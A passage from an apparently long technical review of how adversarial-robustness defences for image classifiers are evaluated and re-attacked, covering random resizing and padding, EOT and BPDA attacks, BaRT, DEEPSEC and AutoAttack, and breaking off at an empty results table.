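Under FGSM-10, the defence gave almost no benefit once the attack was strengthened. The undefended Inception-v3 kept 33.0% accuracy when attacked directly, and the defended one kept 32.8% under the ensemble-pattern attack. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 90.2% and 87.9%, so the random steps did not measurably help there either. The vanilla results alone would make the defence appear to add 19 points to Inception-v3's accuracy.

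Even 62.9% is only an upper bound, and probably a loose one, judging by the paper's own results. Inception-v3 was right only 0.6% of the time on the 21 patterns used to compute the attack, so the attack almost completely succeeded on those patterns and failed mainly to carry over to others. The attack's weakness was probably that it used too few patterns. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy to 0.0% with EOT.

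The scores are also averages over random draws, since Xie and colleagues ran the defended network three times and reported the mean. An average of 62.9% could mean that the network always gets the same 62.9% of images right, or that it gets each image right 62.9% of the time. In the second case, only about 25% of images would survive three attempts in a row. The mean does not distinguish between these cases, and the difference matters a great deal if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

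### Why the single-pattern attack adds almost nothing

In 12 of the 20 combinations, the defended network scored higher under the single-pattern attack than under the vanilla attack. The single-pattern attacker should do better, because the vanilla attacker knows nothing about the defence, while the single-pattern attacker knows that it exists and knows its range of sizes and positions. Compared with the vanilla attack, the single-pattern attack lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points and raised it by at most 4.3, with an average rise of 0.3 points.

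The choice of pattern probably explains much of this. The attacker's one pattern does not resize the image, whereas the defence leaves the size unchanged in only one draw out of 32, if it picks sizes with equal probability. The perturbation is therefore never optimised to survive resizing. A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that even slight resizing can weaken an attack that does not account for it. Xie and colleagues enlarged 330-pixel images by a single pixel, and Inception-v3 still classified 97.8% of them correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had not allowed for the enlargement.

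A paper that reported only the single-pattern result could truthfully state that the attacker knew about the randomisation and the range of its settings, and that the network still kept 97.4% accuracy. This shows only that one way of using that information failed, but most readers would conclude that the defence withstands an informed attacker. For a reader deciding whether to trust the defence, this is arguably worse than seeing only the vanilla result, which would not be presented as evidence about informed attackers.

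The one-pixel experiment also shows that a high vanilla score is weak evidence that randomness helps. Enlarging every image from 330 to 331 pixels involves no random choice, yet this step scored 97.8% against an attacker who ignored it, while the full defence with its 12,528 patterns scored 96.9%. An attacker who knew about the fixed step could include it in the target model, and it would then offer no such protection. In the single-pattern experiment, for example, the target model is a network with fixed padding, and Carlini and Wagner's attack cut its accuracy to 1.1%.

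Xie and colleagues describe all three scenarios as white-box. The attacker has full access to the target model, but in the vanilla scenario the target model is not the defended one. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) criticises another paper for the same practice, arguing that replaying attacks made on an undefended model only measures how well they transfer.

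### A ranking that depends on the scenario

The choice of scenario can also change which network looks best. These are the accuracies of all four defended networks under the two attacks that minimise the change:

| Defended network | DeepFool, vanilla | DeepFool, ensemble-pattern | Carlini and Wagner, vanilla | Carlini and Wagner, ensemble-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 98.3% | 81.3% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
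| ResNet-v2-101 | 97.7% | 80.5% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.7% | 68.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 99.1% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 86.1% |

Inception-ResNet-v2 beats ResNet-v2-101 by half a point under the vanilla version of DeepFool but trails it by 11 points under the ensemble-pattern version. The ranking also reverses under Carlini and Wagner's attack, where Inception-ResNet-v2 goes from a lead of 0.6 points to a deficit of 6.

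The half-point lead in the vanilla scenario is less certain than the 11-point deficit under the ensemble-pattern attack. If the two networks' errors are treated as independent, the lead has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the networks may be level in that scenario. The 11-point deficit has a margin of about 5 points and is very unlikely to be chance. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the 6-point deficit only just exceeds its margin. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because both networks classified the same images.

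Some rankings are more stable. The adversarially trained network comes first in every column, and under FGSM the four networks rank in the same order in the vanilla and ensemble-pattern scenarios at all three budgets. Xie and colleagues suggest that more advanced architectures improve accuracy under the ensemble-pattern version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and give the advantage of ResNet-v2-101 over Inception-v3 as an example. Inception-ResNet-v2 is an exception. They had cited it as an advanced architecture because it lost so little accuracy on unaltered images, but it is less accurate than ResNet-v2-101 under this attack and comes last under DeepFool.

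Dong and colleagues similarly found that varying an attack's budget or number of steps could change which of two defences ranked higher. They therefore consider it hard to call one defence more robust than another from a single configuration.

### A hypothetical rival at 75%

Accuracy differs enough between the scenarios to determine which of two papers' defences looks better. Suppose a new paper proposes a defence for Inception-v3 and reports 75% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, on the same kind of test images. The paper quotes one number from Xie and colleagues to compare its defence with random resizing and padding.

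| How the rival was tested | Xie and colleagues' score in the same scenario | Result | Their score in the other scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla attack | 96.9% | Rival loses by 21.9 points | 62.9% | Rival wins by 12.1 points |
| Ensemble-pattern attack | 62.9% | Rival wins by 12.1 points | 96.9% | Rival loses by 21.9 points |

In the first row, the rival has faced only an attacker who knows nothing about it. Quoting 62.9% for the older defence would make the rival look better, although the older defence did far better in the one scenario that both have faced. In the second row, the rival has faced an attack over many settings of its randomness. If the rival's paper or a later survey compares that result with 96.9% for the older defence, the rival will look worse despite having been tested more carefully.

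The same thing would happen to any rival scoring between 62.9% and 96.9%, even if nobody misreported a number, because both of Xie and colleagues' scores are correct. Quoting the single-pattern score of 97.4% would be worse, because it would seem fairly comparable to the rival's score under an informed attack.

Matching scenarios does not guarantee a fair ranking, because twenty-one patterns might be a reasonable test of one random defence and a very weak test of another. But if a table names the scenario next to each score, readers can at least see whether the attacks being compared are similar. Including the missing scenario would add one column to a paper's table.

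### Test images that every network got right

Xie and colleagues chose their 5,000 images at random from those in the ImageNet validation set that all four undefended networks classified correctly, because they considered it less meaningful to attack an image that a network already gets wrong. This makes it easy to see how much damage an attack does, but the scores can't be compared with scores on a full test set, where an undefended network starts well below 100%.

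Dong and colleagues tested the same kind of defence on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, without this filter. The defence scored 77.0% on unaltered images, compared with 78.0% for an undefended Inception-v3. On the filtered images, defended Inception-v3 scored 97.3%. Most of the 20-point difference between the two defended scores comes from the choice of images.

If Inception-v3 gets 78% of all images right, and still gets 96.9% of those right under the vanilla attack, its accuracy on the full set would be roughly 76%. If it still gets 62.9% right under the ensemble-pattern attack, its accuracy would be roughly 49%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the images that all four networks get right are likely to be easier than the full set of images that Inception-v3 gets right.

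If the hypothetical rival's 75% came from a full test set, the rival would be almost level with Xie and colleagues' defence, even though the latter's 96.9% is 22 points higher.

### How later papers quote the defence

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, proposed a defence that replaces random pixels with neighbouring ones and then removes noise from the image. Their comparison table gives each defence's "destruction rate", the share of successfully attacked images that the defence restores to the correct label.

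| Defence | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 0.478 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Pixel deflection, best version | 0.769 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

The first row matches the vanilla results for Inception-v3. The DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner figures are the accuracies, 98.3% and 96.9%. The FGSM figure is the 65.1% accuracy at a budget of 2 converted to a destruction rate, assuming the defence still classifies correctly every image on which FGSM had failed. According to the caption, the table covers only attacks made without knowledge of the defence and omits the single-pattern and ensemble-pattern results.

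The table's comparison is fair because pixel deflection also faced only unaware attackers here. However, the table omits the 0.969's counterpart of about 0.63, which appears in the same paper. Prakash and colleagues report no informed attack on pixel deflection, so a reader cannot tell whether its score would fall as far.

The text of their paper is less clear than the caption because it doesn't name the attack scenario. It compares pixel deflection's 98% recovery on ResNet-50 under Carlini and Wagner's attack with 97.1% and 98.8% for two of Xie and colleagues' networks. Those two networks score 74.3% and 86.1% in the ensemble-pattern scenario. The 98% comes from a majority vote over ten runs. A single run of pixel deflection scored 92.7%, which would put it below both the 97.1% and the 98.8%.

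Prakash and colleagues fairly point out that this comparison is difficult because the networks differ and Xie and colleagues do not state the L2 size of the perturbations. Prakash and colleagues also describe the predictions as coming from an ensemble of 21 crops, but in the final version of Xie and colleagues' paper, the attack uses the 21 patterns and the defended network classifies each image using one random pattern.

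Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran the defence again instead of quoting its scores. Their own defence removes noise from an image and then uses a neural network to increase its resolution. They computed every attack on undefended networks and used 5,000 images that the network under test had classified correctly. These are the results for Inception-v3:

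| Defence and source of the score | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding, as published | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Random resizing and padding, rerun by Mustafa and colleagues | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Super-resolution | 96.1% | 96.0% |

Super-resolution beats the rerun by about 7 points under both attacks but falls slightly short of the published vanilla scores. The two papers nominally use the same scenario, but that is not enough to make their scores comparable. The images differed, and the attack settings may have differed too. The code may also have mattered, because Mustafa and colleagues used the public code for the defence, and its page, *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, gives a minimum size of 310 pixels instead of 299. That minimum allows 3,794 patterns, fewer than a third of the 12,528 in the paper.

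Their experiments also include an attack that comes close to the missing scenario. DI²-FGSM is a many-step version of FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the perturbation. Its inventors designed it to make adversarial examples transfer better between networks, but the defence uses the same operations. With a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, the defence's accuracy on Inception-v3 was 90.6% against the ordinary many-step version and 7.0% against DI²-FGSM.

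The resemblance between attack and defence cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy with JPEG compression also fell, from 77.5% to 2.1%. Accuracy with super-resolution was much higher, at 67.9%. Every attack in the study was computed without access to the defence, but a table limited to DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack would still have shown random resizing and padding at almost 90%.

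The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the defence performed well against various white-box attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, but its summary of the results does not mention the scenarios. That description fits the vanilla results for the many-step attacks, but not the 32.8% accuracy that Inception-v3 kept under the ensemble-pattern version of FGSM-10. The survey also lists the basic iterative method, a many-step form of FGSM, which was not one of the three attacks that Xie and colleagues tested in their scenarios.

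An omission can also make the original evaluation look worse than it was. Sitawarin and colleagues write that Xie and colleagues did not consider adaptive attacks by an adversary with full knowledge of the transformations. But the ensemble-pattern attacker knows the transformations and their range, and lacks only the random draws, which a defender may legitimately keep secret. The criticism is partly fair, because the attack used this knowledge poorly by fixing 21 patterns in advance. Still, a reader of that sentence alone would not learn that Xie and colleagues had themselves published the drop from 96.9% to 62.9%.

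## Independent attacks on published defences

Xie and colleagues chose the attacks used to test their own defence, and the strongest attack left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. Other researchers have since attacked that defence and several others, mostly under the original threat models. These attacks usually eliminated most of the reported accuracy.

### Averaging over fresh random settings

Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns their defence samples from. They did not try such an attack because they thought it "computationally impossible". They wrote that beating so many patterns at once would take extremely long and "may not even converge".

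A suitable method already existed. In July 2017, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to fool classifiers that may see an object from any angle. They 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same idea works when a defence, not a camera, changes the image. In the targeted version, the attacker looks for the image x′ within the budget that maximises

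E[log P(target label | t(x′))], with t drawn from T

Here T is the distribution of the defence's random settings, t(x′) is the image after one of those settings has changed it, and E is the average over all settings. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. Each step of the attack has three parts:

1. Draw several new settings at random and apply each to the current image.
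2. Compute the gradient for each result and average the gradients.
3. Move the image a small step along the average, then bring it back within the budget.

The error in the estimate depends on how much the gradients differ between settings and how many settings the attacker draws. The number of possible settings hardly matters, just as an opinion poll does not need a larger sample in a larger country. One of the 2017 experiments combined rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes of brightness, which together allow infinitely many settings. On average, the altered images received the target label under 96.4% of random transformations and the true label under 0.9%.

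The ensemble-pattern attack also averages, but over the same 21 patterns at every step. Its perturbation can change 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values and has to work on only those 21 patterns. Many perturbations do, and nothing in the attack favours those that also work on other patterns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe this as overfitting, the term used when a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. EOT draws new patterns at each step, so later draws don't reinforce a change that helps with only one pattern, and only changes that help with most patterns build up.

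Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to attack Inception-v3 defended by random resizing and padding. On 1,000 random ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (8/256), the attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% and produced its randomly chosen target label every time. Accuracy had been 32.8% under one-step FGSM, which had a larger budget of 10/255 (about 0.039) and an easier goal, because any wrong label counted as a success.

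The result holds even if an image counts as lost only when the network gets it wrong ten times out of ten. This rule strongly favours the defence, because one correct classification in ten is enough for the image to count as correct. An attack that worked on 99% of draws for every image would still leave about 10% of the images counted as correct. An accuracy of 0.0% under this rule means the perturbations worked on practically every pattern.

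### Nine defences from one conference

In the same study, Athalye and colleagues examined random resizing and padding along with the eight other defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven of the nine relied on making gradients hard to use, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

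| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the defence paper's own tests | Accuracy after the re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
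| Defense-GAN | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The last two defences, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy. Dashes mark defences for which Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable figure. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that it was not meant as a defence.

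Several of these defences use operations without a useful gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack them, and Raff and colleagues later used it on BaRT. Preprocessing such as JPEG compression changes an image very little, so the simplest form of BPDA needs no imitation network and computes the gradient as if the image had not changed. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. The attacker uses the real preprocessing to compute the network's output, because the attack works far less well, or not at all, if the approximation is used there too.

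The input transformations come from Guo, Rana and colleagues, who tested five ways of changing an image before classification:

- cropping and rescaling
- reducing the number of colour levels
- JPEG compression
- dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly
- "quilting" the image from patches of unaltered photographs

Guo and colleagues' own white-box attacks failed, and they called the attacker's lack of access to the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues used EOT for the cropping, BPDA for the colour reduction and compression, and both for the last two. Accuracy under the strongest of the five defences fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, and every image received the attacker's target label. As with random resizing and padding, the attacker never learned the random choices and needed only their distribution. Guo and colleagues suggested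 quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the process.

The original paper tested stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units, only against a one-step attack. The gradient from a single random draw is a poor guide to how the network behaves on other draws. An attack that took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step lowered accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the example in all ten of ten trials.

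A weak attack can also make a change that weakens a defence look like an improvement. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, was combined with adversarial training in the original paper. The combination kept 80% accuracy under that paper's white-box attack, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training alone. A later independent attack reduced accuracy to 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was weak, because adversarial examples from another network had lowered accuracy further, to 67%.

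### BaRT with better gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues asked whether BaRT's original evaluation had used good enough gradients. In that evaluation, Raff and colleagues accounted for the defence's randomness with EOT, but they took most gradients from networks trained to imitate the transformations, even where an exact gradient existed.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT, changing only how they computed the gradient. They tested two versions of the defence, one with 26 kinds of transformation and one with only the 21 that have exact gradients. Both versions applied ten transformations to each image.

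| Gradient used by the attacker | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks (BPDA), as in the original evaluation | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity: treat each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient | not available | 26.1% |
| Exact where available, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |

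The original method overstates the accuracy of the differentiable version by at least 39 points. It does worse than ignoring the transformations when computing the gradient, which takes no training and almost no extra work. If Raff and colleagues had tried this as a check, they might have noticed that the imitation networks were failing.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. In an imitation network, each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. The networks also learned from untransformed images, but during an attack they receive images already changed by earlier transformations. Because the gradient passes through all ten transformations in turn, one bad imitation can make the final gradient inaccurate.

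The 25.2% is not a corrected version of the 36% that Raff and colleagues reported for ImageNet, because the two experiments differed. Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the computing power for full ImageNet and used Imagenette, a ten-class subset on which random guessing scores 10%. They allowed an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Raff and colleagues helped them with details but could not release their code or trained network, and the replication left out some transformations, one because of a patent and another because it was too slow. The experiment still casts doubt on the 36%, because it shows that the original attack is weak on a close copy of BaRT.

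### A random defence that withstood ordinary EOT

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the most robust defence of this kind they could, using up to 33 differentiable transformations and an automatic search for the best settings. They aimed their strongest attack at this tuned defence, not at BaRT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) blur the distinction between the two experiments in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* when they write that Sitawarin and colleagues broke BaRT with a complicated adaptive attack.

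| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, an evaluation with ordinary EOT would have reported about 70% robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 6.3%. A paper can therefore overstate robust accuracy by more than 64 points even when its attack accounts for the defence's randomness. Adversarial training alone kept 37.1% on the same dataset, so ordinary EOT would also have ranked the weaker defence above it.

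Ordinary EOT was weak here because, with many random transformations in a random order, the gradients vary so much between draws that their average gives a poor direction. To steady the estimate, the new attack averages the network's scores over the draws before computing the loss, uses the same order of transformations for all draws within a step, and gives more weight to the gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. It also keeps some momentum from earlier steps. Fixing the order alone brought ordinary EOT from 70.8% down to 51.4%.

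AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attack algorithms, is a standard test for defences without randomness. It was the weakest attack here, partly because it usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. Against a random defence, that misclassification may be luck, and the network may classify the image correctly on the next draw. Sitawarin and colleagues also used a much harsher count, in which an image was lost if the network misclassified it even once during the attack. Imagenette accuracy by that count was still 77.3%.

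### When one draw per step is enough

Many random defences are much easier to attack than this. Gao and colleagues took five that earlier studies had broken with EOT and attacked them again with a single random draw per step. The 2018 study had broken three of them, and the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues had broken the other two, which were proposed by Xiao and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues. The table gives the number of gradients computed for each image, which measures how much computation the attack needs.

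| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients, one draw per step | Success, one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

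A single draw per step works because the attack draws a new setting each time. If the steps are small, the perturbation adds up the gradients of many settings, which has much the same effect as averaging them. Gao and colleagues conclude that these defences are not random enough to stop even standard attacks.

For random resizing and padding, 200 gradients were enough to break the defence. The 21-pattern attack by Xie and colleagues would have used that many in fewer than ten steps. The attack they considered computationally impossible can therefore take less computation than the one they ran, if the attacker changes the pattern at each step.

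Gao and colleagues compute every gradient for their "standard attacks" on the defended network, with its random step in place, so these are not vanilla attacks. Their result does not support papers that attack only the undefended classifier.

Averaging several draws per step becomes useful when a defence is more random. Gao and colleagues tested networks that add noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1. With 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded on 34.8% of images using 1,000 steps of one draw each, and on 40.3% using 100 steps of ten draws each.

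### Randomness that costs accuracy

More randomness makes a network less accurate on ordinary images if it has not learned to handle the random changes. Gao and colleagues argue that training the network on transformed images restores the lost accuracy but removes much of the protection. They illustrate this with a task where each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean +1 or −1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier guesses the mean from the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which shifts the input and makes it noisier.

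Their formulas give the following accuracies if the added number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5:

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of initially right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defended, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defended and retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
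| Defended, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the last column, and by that measure the defence helps until retraining and voting remove the benefit. By the more usual measure, the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, the defence never helps in this example. It causes errors even without an attack, and the last column excludes those inputs. A score that covers only initially correct images can therefore improve when a defence causes errors on difficult images before any attack.

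Real networks showed a similar trade-off. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images, with an attack budget of 8/255. Before the network was trained on transformed images, the defence stopped a considerable share of attacks but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. After training, accuracy on unaltered images rose above 90%, but the attack succeeded almost every time. This adds to the evidence against BaRT, though the test again used ten classes and fewer transformations than BaRT's strongest version.

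Tramèr and colleagues drew a related lesson from the defences they broke, which is that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent case shows that a re-attack can also go wrong. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own classifier, the changes to the image often looked meaningful to people, such as recognisable features of the target class. They presented this as a side effect of robustness.

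Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-attacked the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking, and they used standard adaptive techniques to get past it. The first version of their paper, from 22 November 2024, contained an error that they later corrected. All the figures are for a stated L-infinity budget of 8/255:

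| Dataset | Accuracy before the re-attack | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 1% | 14% |

The perturbations in the first version could be up to 20 times too large. Fort (2025) identified the cause in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three and 31/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255.

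Changes that large make the test meaningless, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to half its range can turn any photograph uniformly grey.

Fort found the error because his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the changes, gave different results. The first author agreed with his analysis on 10 December, and Tramèr publicly apologised two days later. Carlini and Tramèr had written much of the standard advice on testing defences, so even experienced researchers can make such errors. The corrected paper recommends saving the adversarial examples and checking their size with a separate script, which would have exposed this error immediately.

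The main conclusion still holds after the correction, but the claim of near-zero accuracy does not. The corrected test used 100 images, which gives margins of error of about 6 points for the 11% and 7 points for the 14%, far too small to account for the drop from the original 62% and 48%. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 against his own adaptive attack within the budget, using a larger network than the demonstration model Zhang and colleagues attacked. The 14% and the 20% are upper bounds for different networks, so they do not contradict each other.

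Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks are real failures. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images, a house that the network now called a road and a sea that it called a mountain. Most people agreed with the network when they chose from a short list of classes. If such cases are common, a perturbation within the 8/255 budget can change an image's true class, which the usual definition of robust accuracy assumes cannot happen. But two selected images and a short list of answers are weak evidence. For this to explain the CIFAR-10 result, about half of all test images would have to change class for human viewers too.

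### Refuting a claim and estimating a failure rate

A re-attack refutes a claim of robustness by producing counterexamples. If a paper claims 62% accuracy within a budget and someone finds adversarial examples within that budget for 89% of the test images, the claim is false, however the attacker found them. Anyone with the network and the saved images can check the result. The accuracy that remains after a re-attack is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as it was in the original paper.

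Re-attacks are much weaker evidence of how often published defences fail, because the attackers choose their targets. Sitawarin and colleagues chose BaRT for its impressive results. Gao and colleagues took the five defences in their table from studies that had already broken them, which limits how far their finding about "most stochastic defenses" applies to others. Researchers whose attacks fail also have less to publish, so successful attacks are probably over-represented.

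The 2018 study comes closest to giving a failure rate, because it covered all the defences of one type at one conference, including the two that held up. Seven of the nine failed, but the sample is small. Even if the nine had been randomly selected from all such defences, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 40% to 97%. The study also left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

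Access to code may affect which defences researchers re-attack. Only four of the nine papers in the 2018 study had released complete source code, and Athalye and colleagues reimplemented every defence. Without the original code and trained network, researchers may be able to attack only a copy, as with BaRT, and the result depends partly on how closely the copy matches the original.

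## Competitions, benchmarks and reporting rules

Researchers who re-attack published defences choose which ones to attack. Competitions and benchmarks run the same attacks against many defences, which reduces the effect of that choice and makes it possible to rank them. The rankings still depend on what the attackers know and on how the organisers combine the attacks.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

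The machine-learning conference NIPS held a contest in 2017 in which some teams submitted attacks on ImageNet classifiers and others submitted defences. The organisers ran them against each other under an L-infinity limit. A score of 1 would have meant that a defence labelled every image correctly under every attack. Xie and colleagues entered a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. It scored 0.924 over 156 attacks and came second of 107 defence teams. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

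The random steps cut the error from 22.7% to 7.6%, a large gain. In one respect this is better evidence than the tables in a defence paper, because Xie and colleagues had no part in choosing the attacks, which rival teams wrote and wanted to succeed.

However, the score is an average over attacks. If 11 of the 156 attacks had fooled the entry on every image, and it had kept 99.4% accuracy under the other 145, it would still have scored 0.924. A real attacker would use one of the 11. The average also depends on how strong the other teams' attacks are, since every weak attack raises the defences' scores.

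The attackers also could not inspect rival entries, so they could not compute a perturbation through this entry's random steps. But they could prepare attacks against the adversarially trained network underneath, which was public. This may explain part of the gap between 0.773 and 0.924, because an attack fitted to that network alone should lose some of its effect when the image is resized.

The contest therefore came closest to the vanilla scenario in Xie and colleagues' paper, where the same kind of network with random steps kept 94.3% to 99.1% accuracy. EOT later reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding to 0.0%, but that test used an ordinary Inception-v3, so it does not show how the competition entry would have done. The 0.924 score is useful to someone whose attackers cannot learn how the system works, but it does not estimate robust accuracy against an informed attacker.

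### Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC (Ling et al., 2019) is a software platform that reimplements many attacks and defences so that researchers can compare them. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) argues that the platform's results greatly misrepresent both the attacks and the defences.

His first objection is that DEEPSEC tested its defences only with attacks computed on undefended networks, although it called the tests white-box. He also objects to averaging over attacks. DEEPSEC rated a defence called NAT the best on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average accuracy, but under earlier attacks NAT had been less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues for every measure of distortion.

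DEEPSEC's averages also mixed norms, so they measure robustness to an attacker who chooses attacks at random, which nobody attacking a real system would do. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% on this scale would mean the attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (L-infinity 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%) and then picking at random from the available attacks in that norm.

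Some comparisons between attacks used a different set of images for each attack. DEEPSEC tested defended networks only on altered images that had already fooled the undefended one. An attack called LLC produced 134 such images from 1,000 originals, and 39% of them, about 52 images, also fooled an adversarially trained network. Its stronger, many-step version produced 1,000, and 16.3% of them, or 163 images, fooled the same network. The stronger attack therefore fooled the defended network on about three times as many images, but its reported success rate was less than half as high.

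Carlini also found errors in the code. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on MNIST, while his own version reached 66% on the same network. Chance does not explain the difference, since DEEPSEC's version averaged 32.7% when he ran it 16 times, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be convincing, but DEEPSEC gave no error bars.

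Carlini examined only four of DEEPSEC's attack implementations and one of its defences, so his critique does not show that all of its code was wrong. But all five had at least one significant flaw, and correcting the code would not have fixed the averages or the choice of target network.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a more demanding common test. They wanted an attack that anyone could run without tuning it to a particular defence, since poor tuning had spoiled many evaluations. Their attack ensemble, AutoAttack, has four parts:

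- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far.
- **APGD with a different loss**, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
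- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again aiming at nine classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The DLR loss addresses a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose a classifier gives the true label a score of 9 and the next two labels 8 and 5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it pushes the probability of the true label so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. For a correctly classified image, the basic DLR loss is

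−(true label's score − second-highest score) / (true label's score − third-highest score)

This is −1/4 both before and after the multiplication. The targeted version that AutoAttack uses has a slightly different formula but the same property.

The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, named after the researchers who proposed them, under each part of the ensemble attack and under all four parts combined image by image. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for the first three networks and 0.031 for the last.

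| Network | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
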